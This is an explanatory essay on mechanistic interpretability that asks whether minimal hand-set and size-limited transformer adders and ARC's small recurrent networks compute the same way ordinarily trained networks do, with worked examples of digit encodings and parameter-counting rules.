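# Do minimal neural networks show what ordinary training learns?

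## What "minimal", "distributed" and "esoteric" mean

An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps that use a list of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Given an input, each step produces intermediate numbers, called activations, and the last step produces the output. People rarely choose the weights. Instead, a program starts with random weights, determined by a number called the seed, and adjusts them many thousands of times to lower the error on example data. The resulting network can do its task perfectly without anyone knowing how. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's mechanism, meaning the causal steps between input and output.

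Much of the field studies small networks because a person can read fifty weights one at a time, but not a billion. But studying small networks helps us understand larger ones only if both work in the same way, and recent work on addition has made that hard to assume.

Papailiopoulos maintains the AdderBoard, a public leaderboard for the smallest transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that can add two ten-digit numbers. An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right, producing its answer one digit at a time. As of April 2026, the best entry with hand-set weights had 10 parameters and the best trained entry had 62. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reports a trained adder with 57. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports a 5-parameter adder that passes the AdderBoard's checking script. The earlier best was 6 parameters, which is disputed, or 10 if counted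 strictly. Papailiopoulos explains the gap between hand-set and trained entries by noting that hand-set weights don't have to be ones that training could discover.

An adder with ten or fewer parameters exists, while trained adders are several times larger even when their designers try to use as few parameters as possible. Ordinary training, in a network with far more capacity than the task needs, might produce the same computation in a less compact form, or it might produce a different computation. People tend to conflate the terms "minimal", "distributed" and "esoteric", which mean different things.

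Comparing two networks weight by weight won't settle the question, because many settings of the weights compute exactly the same function. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives a simple example. If a network's word vectors are multiplied by any invertible matrix $M$, and the weights applied to them by $M^{-1}$, the individual numbers change but the outputs do not. Any useful comparison has to examine what the weights do together.

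### Small in what?

Which network counts as "smallest" depends on how size is measured, and there are at least five ways to measure it: the number of parameters, the number of non-zero weights, the sum of the squared weights, the length of the shortest full description of the network, and the number of dimensions its activations occupy.

A network's parameter count depends partly on the counting rules. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes an adder with hand-set weights that has 95 parameters counting every non-zero entry, or 36 excluding identity matrices, which only copy their input. It estimates that further reuse and some changes to the architecture could reduce the figure to 28, 22 or 12. A later version in *TinyAdder*, the accompanying code, reaches 9 by counting each distinct number once and generating the digits 0 to 9 with a built-in function, though a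 comment in the code says this is pushing the rules.

Contests count parameters by different rules. Papailiopoulos counts each unique parameter once after weight tying (using the same parameters in two or more places) and doesn't count fixed positional encodings, the numbers that mark each symbol's position in the sequence. The rival contest in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* also counts tied weights once, but it includes frozen parameters and most stored constants. Zarechnev's adder has 57 learned numbers and ten frozen ones, so its count under Paradigm's rule could be 67 or more, depending on how the code stores them.

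Description length is meant to close such loopholes because it counts the bits needed for everything: the architecture, the constants and the precision of each number. The ten parameters of one network at 64-bit precision take 640 bits, as many as the forty parameters of another at 16-bit precision, even though the first network has a quarter as many parameters. But description length depends on the language used to describe the network, and nobody has agreed on one for these contests.

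The sum of squared weights matters because training often penalises it directly. Weight decay, a standard penalty, shrinks every weight in proportion to its size and so favours solutions with a small sum of squares. This can conflict with keeping the weight count small, even when there are only two weights.

Suppose a model outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. In every training example, the two inputs are equal, $x_1 = x_2 = x$, and the correct output is $2x$. Any pair of weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ then fits the training data perfectly.

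| Weights | Non-zero weights | Sum of squares | Output on the unseen input (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Minimising the number of non-zero weights gives (2, 0). Weight decay pulls towards (1, 1), the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. If the rules allow weight tying, (1, 1) is a single parameter used twice, so the two solutions have the same parameter count. The last column is the most important. The first model uses only its first input and the second adds both inputs, so they are different mechanisms that give the same outputs on all the training data.

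Spreading a computation over more neurons can increase the sum of squared weights even as each weight shrinks, so a small norm does not always mean that the computation is spread out. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) gives a construction for modular addition, which is addition that wraps round at some number $p$, as hours do on a clock. The basic version uses $8p$ hidden neurons. The wider version makes $k$ copies of them and divides every weight by the cube root of $k$. With eight copies, every weight, including the largest, is half as large. Each squared weight is then a quarter as large, but there are eight times as many, so the sum of squares doubles.

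The optimiser matters too. A comment under *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* describes a linear model with one weight shared by all the training examples and 100 weights that each serve a single example. Relying almost entirely on the shared weight would give the smallest sum of squared weights. But AdamW, a common training algorithm with built-in weight decay, treated the shared weight like the others when it used all the data at every step.

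### Local, distributed and superposed

The next distinction is between local and distributed representations. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a representation local if each entity has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. A hundred identical copies of a unit that responds only to the digit 7 are therefore not a distributed representation, because none of them helps represent any other digit.

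Their best argument for distribution is efficiency. Suppose units must encode a point in a $k$-dimensional space, and each unit responds to a zone of radius $r$. If the zones are small and don't overlap (a local code), precision grows only as the $k$-th root of the number of units, so doubling the precision in six dimensions takes 64 times as many units. If the zones are large and overlap, precision is proportional to $n r^{k-1}$ for $n$ units. Doubling the radius in six dimensions then makes the code 32 times more precise with no extra units, even though each unit alone locates the point less precisely. Large zones fail if too many points are present at once, and they help only where neighbouring points should have similar effects.

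Olah (2023) argues in an informal note, *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, that "distributed" covers two competing strategies. His example, borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, is a set of neurons that must represent coloured shapes. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes. A local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each pair. A compositional code needs eight, four for colour and four for shape, and a green square switches on one of each. A dense code needs only four, because four on-off neurons have sixteen possible patterns, one for each pair.

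The compositional code and the dense code are both "distributed", but they have different strengths. A later layer can read "green" from the compositional code with a simple weighted sum, but generally not from the dense code, because the patterns for green things may have nothing in common. According to Olah, $m$ bits can hold either about $m$ features that combine freely or exponentially many items that never combine, and recovering those items takes a non-linear step.

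Olah calls the second strategy superposition. As Elhage and colleagues define it for ordinary continuous activations, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. This causes interference, because activating one feature slightly activates others. They trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually all active, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, and so seldom interfered with each other, networks of this kind began to store more features than they had dimensions.

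Olah also sets aside a third sense of "distributed" as trivial. Rotating a local code, as with the matrix $M$ above, makes every unit take part in representing everything but leaves the geometry unchanged. Anyone who claims that a network's representation is distributed should specify which sense they mean, because otherwise the claim may be about the choice of axes.

### Four marks of an esoteric solution

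"Esoteric" is an informal word for a solution that works only through an exact or unusual arrangement that ordinary training is unlikely to reach. The word is little more than a criticism unless we can measure how esoteric a solution is, which we can do by measuring four things.

**Precision.** The adder in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* holds the entire running sum in one activation. That takes at least eleven decimal digits, and the 32-bit numbers common in machine learning carry about seven, so the adder uses 64-bit numbers instead. Hinton and colleagues warned in a footnote that a single unit can hold an infinite amount of information if its activity level can have arbitrary precision. Rounding the weights and activations to fewer and fewer bits until accuracy collapses shows how much precision a network relies on.

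**Fragility.** This test changes the network's weights slightly. In the same adder, one constant, the logarithm of 10, makes the weight of a digit change tenfold with each step along the sequence. An error of one part in a billion in that constant shifts the weight of the billions digit by about 20 units relative to the ones digit, which is enough to make the answer wrong. But extreme constants are not always fragile. The network also contains a bias of −30, which keeps an exponential curve clean, and a somewhat more negative number would presumably work as well.

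**Recurrence** is how often the same mechanism appears when the same architecture is trained from many seeds. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses agreement between seeds as its standard for comparing networks trained with different learning rules. In its reference networks, what remained after subtracting the known mechanism correlated at only 0.235 between seeds, which suggests that no second computation was common to all of them.

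Recurrence depends on the training recipe as well as the solution. Zarechnev found that about one seed in ten learned to add under an early recipe at 75 parameters. Under a later recipe at 74 parameters, with much more training on sums with long chains of carries, all three seeds learned to add, though three is a small sample. Successful seeds may also add in different ways, so a high success rate doesn't show that the same solution recurs.

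**Special equipment.** Some solutions need components or weight sharing that ordinary networks lack. Zarechnev's 57-parameter network uses one matrix for three purposes. In an untied version, two of the matrices it replaces had a cosine similarity of −0.30, so training had not made them alike on its own. The hand-set adder uses a modified softmax (the function that turns attention scores into proportions) and applies a distance penalty to only one of its attention heads. Its author doubts that a transformer could feasibly learn the solution, citing the lack of training in double precision and the very large output scores, which would make training unstable.

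A network can have some of these marks without the others. The 57-parameter network scores high on special equipment, but a generic training algorithm found its weights in about five minutes. It seems better to report the four measurements than to argue over whether the label applies.

None of the four depends on how many units carry the information, so distributed and esoteric are separate properties. A network can be distributed, esoteric, both or neither.

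- *Distributed and ordinary.* *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports networks trained to add modulo 23 with 512 hidden neurons. Each neuron settles on one frequency, together they cover all 11 available frequencies, and the same pattern emerges in every run from random weights.
- *Local and ordinary.* Elhage and colleagues point to InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which single neurons in the early layers respond to curves. Nobody designed them to.
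- *Local and esoteric.* The hand-set adder, with its eleven-digit sum in one activation.
- *Distributed and esoteric.* Take that same sum and copy it into 512 units in random proportions, so that every unit now takes part in representing every number. Averaging over 512 independently noisy copies improves precision by a factor of about 23, or between one and two decimal digits. Seven digits become a little over eight, and the task still needs eleven.

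The last case is artificial, but it illustrates why we shouldn't assume that a computation is robust because it is spread across a whole layer, or that it is a trick because it is in one neuron.

### The ten digits, four ways

The digits 0 to 9 are a good worked example because the same encodings appear in hand-set, size-limited and ordinarily trained networks. In the table, the separate units have length 1, the line has steps of 1, and the circle has radius 1. The helix is that circle with a rise of 0.1 per digit.

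| Encoding | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours | Distance from 0 to 9 | What addition looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate units | 10 | 1.41 | 1.41 | Look up the pair in a table of 100 |
| Points on a line | 1 | 1 | 9 | Add the positions |
| Points on a circle | 2 | 0.62 | 0.62 | Add the angles |
| Points on a helix | 3 | 0.63 | 1.09 | Add the angles and the heights |

When a network represents the ten digits with ten separate units, every digit is equally far from every other. The geometry doesn't reflect that 7 lies between 6 and 8, so the network has to store the answer for each pair, such as 6 + 8.

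On a line the sum is 14, and the network must detect at the end that 14 exceeds 9, write a 4 and carry a 1. Reading a digit off a line is also tricky. Networks usually score each candidate digit by a weighted sum and output the one with the highest score. If the candidates are points on a straight line through the origin, only the two at the ends can ever score highest. One remedy is to give candidate $d$ the score $2dx - d^2$ for a position $x$, which is highest for the digit nearest to $x$. The scores then lie on a parabola, which is probably what "parabolic" refers to in several of the hand-coded AdderBoard entries.

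On a circle, the ten digits sit 36 degrees apart, and 9 is next to 0. Adding the angles for 6 (216 degrees) and 8 (288 degrees) gives 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 4. This gives the correct last digit without a test for overflow, but it loses the carry. The encoding is called periodic because it repeats after a fixed period, here 10. Adding two angles takes more than adding their vectors because it requires products, as in $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$, so the network needs a non-linear step.

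*Grokking Can Be Steered* describes earlier research on the output step of networks trained on modular addition. These networks give each candidate $c$ a score of $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, summed over several frequencies $k$, and the score peaks at the correct answer. The extra frequencies widen the gap between the correct answer and its rivals. With ten digits and one circle, the correct answer scores 1 and its nearest rivals 0.81. With a second circle, on which each digit is a step of 108 degrees, the correct answer scores 2 and no rival exceeds 0.5. The second circle makes the encoding both less minimal and less esoteric. It now takes four dimensions where two would do, but it tolerates far more noise.

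A helix adds a height that grows with the number. The sum 6 + 8 lands at 144 degrees and height 1.4, directly above 4, which is at height 0.4. The angle gives the digit to write, and the height shows whether to carry. Large language models seem to use similar encodings. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 inside the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The number 17 is at positions 1, 2, 7 and 17 on these circles, respectively.

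The write-up of Zarechnev's 57-parameter adder calls its digit embeddings circular, but the ten digits occupy only 69 degrees of the circle, with 0 and 9 at opposite ends, so they form a bent line that doesn't wrap round. This arc solves the same read-out problem as the parabola, because a linear read-out can give any point on it the highest score. The same network does contain a true helix, with a period of 10 and a rise of 0.15 per step, but it encodes a digit's place in the number, not its value, and the network's designer fixed it before training.

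## Networks whose weights are set by hand

If a network with hand-set weights adds correctly, then at least one setting of its weights performs addition. Papailiopoulos calls the AdderBoard's hand-coded entries constructive proofs that an architecture can represent addition. A working ten-parameter adder also proves that addition needs no more than ten parameters, at least under the same counting rules.

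Training may not find a solution that was set by hand. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that lower the error, and sometimes no series of such steps leads to the solution. The solution can also occupy so small a region of the possible weights that training from random starting weights almost never reaches it. Other solutions of the same size may work quite differently.

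### The AdderBoard's rules

The contest grew out of a test in which Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding assistants, Claude Code and Codex, to train the smallest ten-digit adder they could. Claude Code's adder had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644. Other people then submitted much smaller ones. The leaderboard now has separate lists for trained and hand-coded entries.

An entry must contain at least one self-attention layer, in which each position in the sequence takes a weighted average of information from the positions up to and including its own. The network must also output the answer one symbol at a time, with each symbol fed back in as input. The surrounding code can't help with the addition, so it may not pair up the digits or pass a carry from one step to the next. Papailiopoulos's test is whether the same code would perform a different task with different weights. Entrants can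 choose the input format, including reversed digits, as long as it is fixed and doesn't encode the answer.

Besides the 10,000 random sums, the checking script runs ten edge cases. These matter because random sums almost never contain long chains of carries. A carry from the ones place runs through the other nine places only if the two digits in each of those places sum to 9, which happens about once in a billion random sums. A network could fail on every such sum and still get a perfect score on the random ones.

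The exemption for fixed positional encodings is a large loophole for hand-coded networks, because the designer can put a constant specific to addition into the encoding.

### Litzenberger's adder, step by step

Alex Litzenberger built the 36-parameter adder in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*. He wanted anyone who opened the file to recognise the network as a transformer, and he dropped one promising idea because he knew of no ordinary network that used it.

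Litzenberger's network computes the total as a single quantity and then extracts the digits from left to right, instead of adding column by column and carrying as schoolchildren do.

**Place values.** Both numbers are padded to ten digits and the answer to eleven, with the largest place first. Markers stand at the start, the plus sign and the equals sign. One activation holds the value of each digit, so the digits lie on a line. The network uses attention to get the place value it needs to turn a 4 in the tens place into 40. A method called ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance. Attention weights are exponentials of the scores, so a penalty of $\log 10$ per step makes a marker's weight fall tenfold with each step away from it.

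Each marker restarts the sequence of powers. After the equals sign, the signal has the opposite sign, so the digits of the answer are subtracted from the total. The signal must also be ten times as large, because the answer has an extra place. The padding keeps the markers eleven positions apart, so the designer knows how much of an old marker's signal remains at each restart and can allow for it.

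Ordinary softmax would spoil this because it divides the weights by their total. If all the weights shrink together, their shares stay the same. Litzenberger therefore uses a variant called softmax1, which adds 1 to the denominator:

$$\frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Even this gives a nearly tenfold decay at each step only if the exponentials are much smaller than 1. For a single marker with a starting score of 0, the weights at distances 0, 1 and 2 would be 0.5, 0.091 and 0.0099, so the first step would shrink the weight by a factor of 5.5 instead of 10. A bias of −30 makes the exponentials smaller than $10^{-13}$, so the decay is almost exactly tenfold.

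Next, a feed-forward layer that can multiply two activations combines each digit with its place value. The single attention head in the second layer weights every position so far equally. Because attention averages its inputs, the head's output over $N$ positions is the running sum divided by $N+1$, where the extra 1 comes from softmax1. The network has no easy way to multiply by $N+1$, so Litzenberger also divides the other side of the comparison by $N+1$. A head in the first layer supplies the factor $1/(N+1)$ by averaging a value of 1 at the start marker with zeros everywhere else.

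**Choosing a digit.** Let $R$ be the part of the total not yet written and $P$ the current place value. Each candidate digit $d$ gets the score

$$-\left|R-\left(d+\tfrac12\right)P\right|$$

and the network outputs the digit with the highest score. If $R$ lies between $dP$ and $(d+1)P$, the nearest midpoint belongs to $d$, which is the largest digit that fits. The network builds the absolute value from two ReLU units (a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero), one for the error and one for its negative.

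The same scheme can add two-digit inputs such as 47 and 85. When the network reaches the equals sign, the total is 40 + 7 + 80 + 5 = 132.

| Remaining total | Place value | Two nearest midpoints | Distances | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 100 | 150 and 50 | 18 and 82 | 1 |
| 32 | 10 | 35 and 25 | 3 and 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2, after rounding up |

At the equals sign there are seven symbols, including the start marker. The activation is therefore 132/8 = 16.5, and the two nearest midpoints become 18.75 and 6.25, which gives the same digit. No step in the calculation handled the carry from 7 + 5.

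The last row is a tie, and Litzenberger notes that the final digit must be rounded up. The same tie occurs earlier if only zeros remain, as in 300. Adding any number between 0 and 1 to the total would break every such tie correctly.

This running sum is why the network needs double precision. The total can reach almost 20 billion, where single-precision numbers are 2,048 apart, so rounding would lose at least the last three digits of the answer before the network had produced the first. Storing the total to the nearest whole number takes 35 binary digits, and double precision has 53, which leaves some room for error in the place values.

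### From 95 parameters to 12

Some of the lower counts for this adder come from changes to the network, and others only from changes to the rules.

| Count | What changes |
|---|---|
| 95 | Every non-zero entry counts |
| 36 | Identity matrices become free, and a value copied to several outputs counts once |
| 28 | The candidate digits reuse the digit values from the input embedding, shifted and rescaled |
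| about 22 | Some heads use a different fixed positional encoding to select positions |
| about 12 | The embedding becomes free as well |

The steps to 36 and 12 change only how parameters are counted, while the steps to 28 and 22 would change the network itself. Even the starting figure of 95 leaves out entries that are zero. In the Hacker News discussion *Smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers*, ks2048 (2026) pointed out that the embedding is a 14-by-5 matrix and that all 70 entries could be called parameters. Litzenberger replied that most of them are zero and that a sparse matrix with 14 entries would do the same job. He also concedes in his write-up that the ALiBi slope should arguably count as a parameter.

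ks2048 also asked whether anyone had tried training the 36-parameter architecture from random weights. Nobody in the thread reported having done so. Litzenberger answered that this version is impossible without double precision, so one might guess that gradient descent isn't suited to finding it. That is a reasonable guess, but it isn't an experiment.

His second reason concerns the output scores, which he multiplied by a large factor to outweigh leftover activations. A correct answer depends only on the order of the scores, but a training loss also depends on their size. With scores this large, a small error in one weight can raise the loss from near zero to an enormous value. Litzenberger expects that training could find some analogous algorithm, and he finds the gap between algorithms a person can code and those gradient descent can learn an interesting question.

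### The ten-parameter entry

The leading hand-coded entry, by lokimorty, seems to work column by column, with an explicit carry. Papailiopoulos lists it as a single layer, adapted from the Qwen language models, with two-dimensional activations, one attention head and two hidden units. Its listed tricks are a rotary encoding with period 19, a "parametric tied embedding", "gate tying via algebraic identity" and a "merged carry scalar".

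A rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to their position. With a period of 19, vectors 19 positions apart are rotated to the same angle. If the input format puts matching digits of the two numbers 19 positions apart, one head can pick out both at once. This probably happens here, since the listing for a related 20-parameter entry describes its period-19 encoding as "digit routing". Papailiopoulos divides addition into three parts: lining up the digits, adding each pair, and passing on the carry. In this network, the first part appears to be handled by the encoding's period, a constant that isn't included in the parameter count.

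The parametric embedding replaces a table of ten digit vectors with a formula, and tying means that the same vectors are used to read the input and score the output. The embedding in the 20-parameter entry is labeled quadratic, which suggests the parabola described earlier, a curve that needs only two dimensions.

For the carry, the 20-parameter entry lists two "hinges", which are ReLU units that switch on at chosen points. For whole numbers $s$, the expression

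$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s-9)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-10)$$

is 0 up to 9 and 1 from 10 onwards. For 6 + 8 = 14, it gives 5 − 4 = 1, so the network writes 14 − 10 = 4. An adder that writes the ones digit first doesn't have to store the carry for the next column, because the digits already on the page reveal it. If 7 + 5 produced a 2, the difference is 10, so there was a carry. In general, the difference between the two input digits' sum and the output digit is 9 or 10 after a carry, and 0 or −1 otherwise.

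The same contributor's earlier version had 12 parameters. Judging by the listed tricks, the contributor reduced the count by choosing constants so that one number could replace several. This lowers the number of parameters without simplifying the algorithm.

Double precision isn't a general feature of hand-coded adders. Of the 21 on the leaderboard, only two list it: Litzenberger's and a 33-parameter adder that also uses ALiBi, in its case to sum over earlier digits when working out the carry. The demand for precision comes from packing many digits into one activation. (Nor is "hand-coded" always literal, since seven of the 21 entries credit AI tools.)

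### Trained and hand-built networks for the same task

The adders can't be compared directly with trained versions, because nobody has published a trained network with Litzenberger's architecture. *AlgZoo* (2026) comes closer to allowing a direct comparison. It is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI alignment. The family that ARC studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a list.

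These networks are recurrent, meaning that they read the list one number at a time and update a set of hidden activations $h$ at each step:

$$h_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t+W^{hi}x_t)$$

The hidden activations start at zero. After the network processes the last number, a matrix $W^{oh}$ turns the hidden activations into one score per position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. With $d$ hidden neurons and $n$ numbers, the network has $d+d^2+nd$ parameters. ARC measured accuracy on random numbers drawn from a normal distribution.

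| Numbers in the list | Parameters of the trained network | Trained accuracy | Hand-built accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | 100% |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% |

With two numbers, the second-largest is just the smaller. ARC's hand-built network for this case has the weights

$$W^{hi}=\begin{pmatrix}+1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&+1\\+1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{oh}=\begin{pmatrix}+1&-1\\-1&+1\end{pmatrix}.$$

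After the first number, the two neurons hold its positive and negative parts. The matrix $W^{hh}$ recombines them into $-x_0$ and $x_0$. Adding the second number gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0-x_1)$, and the final scores are $x_1-x_0$ and $x_0-x_1$. For the inputs 3 and 1, the scores are −2 and 2, so the network correctly picks the second position. It gives the right answer for any two different numbers.

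The trained network has the same structure. ARC rescaled its neurons, which changes the weights but not the outputs, so that the entries of $W^{hi}$ became exactly +1 and −1. Every other weight then had the same sign as in the hand-built network. The diagonal entries of $W^{hh}$ lay between −1 and 0, and the other two were at least 1. The difference between the scores is $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, where the positive coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ depend on which neurons are active. In four of the six input regions, the coefficients can differ without causing an error. In the other two they need to be equal, and training had matched them to about one part in 2,048. The remaining mismatch accounts for the error rate.

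ARC considers this network fully understood by a standard it calls surprise accounting, which counts, in bits, the coincidences an explanation relies on and compares the total with how much optimisation went into the network. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights accounts for 14 bits, comparing coefficients in the four harmless regions adds 4, and the two near-matches add 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much optimisation as training had to supply.

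ARC's hand-set network and the trained one use the same mechanism. But ARC designed its network by studying the trained one, so the agreement isn't independent evidence. This is also a case of size-limited training, because a network with only two hidden neurons could have learned few other mechanisms.

ARC's analysis of the 32-parameter network is similar, but it relies on approximate symmetries, and ARC is less sure that it is complete. This analysis also led to a hand-built network that is more accurate than the trained one. The trained networks may be less accurate partly because training minimised a smooth error measure, with a little weight decay, rather than the number of wrong answers.

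### What ARC and its readers found in the 432-parameter network

With ten numbers and 16 hidden neurons, the comparison becomes harder. ARC recovered the work of five neurons. Neurons 2 and 4 form a nearly separate pair that tracks the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of the pair's previous values, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero. For the inputs 2, 5, 3 and 7:

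| New number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Neuron 7 then gives the gap between the largest number so far and the latest one. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the second-to-last number, and neuron 1 leaves out the third-to-last. ARC calls these last two "leave-one-out" maxima. They are useful because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and it then becomes the second-largest. In the list above, leaving out 7 lowers the maximum to 5.

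ARC turned this idea into a hand-built network with a leave-one-out maximum for each of the ten positions. It is 99% accurate but needs 22 hidden neurons. By the formula above, that makes 726 parameters, well over the trained network's 432, though many of the 726 may be zero. For addition, by contrast, the smallest hand-coded networks have far fewer parameters than even Zarechnev's 57-parameter trained adder. A person's cleanest design isn't necessarily the most compact, and the trained network here has too few neurons to hold ARC's design.

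Most of the remaining 11 neurons are densely connected, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its own design. The approximations in its analysis become less accurate as the neurons get more complicated. ARC set a public challenge to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by testing it on random lists.

One of the readers who took this up, a commenter under *AlgZoo*, fitted neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a linear formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in those neurons, though only about 95% in some subsets of the data. The commenter hadn't examined most of the other neurons and didn't know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

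Martin Keane, another reader, proposed an answer to that question. He reported that the hidden activations follow a spiral over time, and that the output weights convert the angle on the spiral into scores for the positions. The main spiral has the same shape whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. An offset about a quarter of the main spiral's size shifts the scores towards the second-largest number's position and away from the largest's.

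The spiral resembles the circular encodings in the previous section, but it represents a position in the list, not the size of a number. It may also be due in large part to the architecture. As long as the same neurons stay active, a recurrent network multiplies its hidden activations by the same matrix at every step. Many matrices rotate and stretch a vector, and repeating this traces out a spiral. The evidence is weak because it comes from forum comments about one network.

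Keane also found that the network reached 100% accuracy when he set every input except the two largest to zero. This suggests that its errors come from interference by the other eight numbers. Someone replied asking him to use his description to estimate the network's accuracy from the weights rather than from observed correlations. He later worked out which neurons are active at each stage, which reduces the network to a series of linear steps, but he wasn't sure that this met the request.

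### Are these solutions esoteric?

The two networks need very different numerical precision. Litzenberger's adder needs at least 35 binary digits in one activation. ARC's ten-parameter network, whose weights are all +1 or −1, would work at almost any precision that can represent the inputs.

The networks differ just as much in fragility. In the adder, an error of one part in a billion in the ALiBi slope can produce a wrong answer. In the two-number network, if the coefficients that should match differ by a small fraction $\varepsilon$, the error rate is about $\varepsilon/2\pi$, so a 1% mismatch would cause about one mistake in 630 lists. Training can approach such a solution gradually, because each improvement in the match removes some errors. The fragility of the 432-parameter network is harder to judge. Keane found that removing almost any neuron sharply reduced its accuracy, but removing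 a neuron is a much bigger disturbance than slightly changing a weight.

ARC's networks also use a standard recurrent layer, with no shared weights and no constants left out of the parameter count. The adder depends on softmax1, a slope tuned to base ten and, according to *TinyAdder*, a first layer in which only two of the five attention heads do anything. The ten-parameter adder needs extensive weight tying and a positional encoding whose period appears to fit the input format.

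Recurrence is the only mark that nobody has measured for either case. Training Litzenberger's architecture from many random seeds would test his guess directly. For the ten-number task, ARC has released five more networks with the same architecture, each trained from a different seed. ARC thinks the official networks are probably fairly similar to the one it studied but hasn't analysed them, so the leave-one-out maxima and the spiral have been found in only one network so far.

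## Networks trained under a tight parameter limit

The people who build the smallest trained adders spend much of their effort helping gradient descent reach a solution. Each network therefore combines what it learned in training with what its designer supplied, which complicates the evidence about what ordinary training learns.

### From 6,080 parameters to 57

Papailiopoulos lists 19 trained adders. The table shows some of the main steps, with Zarechnev's smallest network added at the end.

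| Parameters | New idea | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6,080 | Two layers, 16-dimensional activations | 100% |
| 1,644 | Pairs of digits become single symbols | 99.04% |
| 777 | The same vectors read the input and score the output | 99.69% |
| 311 | Products of thinner matrices replace the large ones | 99.999% |
| 234 | A four-parameter formula gives the positions | 99.91% |
| 62 | A three-parameter formula gives the digit vectors, and several matrices do double duty | 100% |
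| 57 | One matrix does three jobs | 100% |

Replacing a 7-by-14 matrix with a 7-by-3 matrix and a 3-by-14 matrix reduces the number of parameters from 98 to 63.

Several entrants reported a sharp drop in accuracy at around 800 parameters. The best entries are now more than ten times smaller, so the drop came from the designs of the time and wasn't a limit on what training can find. Training may also be able to find adders with fewer than 57 parameters, although none seem to have appeared by October 2026. Ganesan's five-parameter adder doesn't count here because an AI agent designed it from the contest rules.

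Zarechnev published the 57-parameter result himself, in a write-up that lists Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as co-author. In his code repository, he describes the write-up as a weekend project and "not a real scientific paper". Anyone can check the network's accuracy by running the AdderBoard's script, which takes about 80 seconds. The explanations of how the network works are harder to check and deserve more caution.

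### What the designer supplied

Zarechnev started from another entrant's 242-parameter network and removed 185 parameters in twelve steps. The resulting network has one layer and five activations at each position in the sequence, two for the digit and three for its place in the number. The least significant digit comes first in both the inputs and the answer.

| Part of the network | Fixed by the designer | Left to training |
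|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ten evenly spaced points on a circle | Radius, starting angle and step (3 parameters) |
| Places | A helix, the same for both inputs and the answer | Two special positions (6) |
| Attention | Compares places only, with one matrix for both sides of the comparison | That matrix and one angle (13) |
| Attention output | A product of a column and a row | The column and the row (10) |
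| Hidden layer | Two units without biases | Their input weights (10) |
| Link between digits and activations | One matrix in three roles | That matrix (10) |
| Rescaling of activations | The same five factors in three places | The factors (5) |

The network uses one matrix in three roles to connect the two-dimensional space of digits to the five activations. The matrix transforms the digits before attention averages them, writes the hidden layer's result back into the activations, and converts the final activations into a point that the network compares with the ten digit vectors.

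The single angle in the attention row makes the attention scores depend on direction. A transformer predicts each answer digit from the position of the symbol before it, so it has to attend one place ahead. When both sides of the comparison use the same matrix, place 3 gives place 4 the same score that place 4 gives place 3, so the scores don't distinguish ahead from behind. Rotating one side by the learned angle, 28 degrees, breaks this symmetry. Zarechnev took this technique from a hand-coded adder.

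Lining up the digits is one of the three parts of addition, and here the designer did much of it. Matching digits of the two numbers have identical positions before training starts. An earlier, 74-parameter version learned the helix's four constants, and Zarechnev froze them because they had ended up near the standard values. For example, the learned radius was 3.56, and he later fixed it at 3.5. Training probably also started from those values, which would make the match weaker evidence that training finds them. The helix's circle has ten steps only because the numbers have ten digits, and twelve-digit numbers would need twelve steps in any base. This contradicts the write-up's claim that the circle captures the periodicity of base ten.

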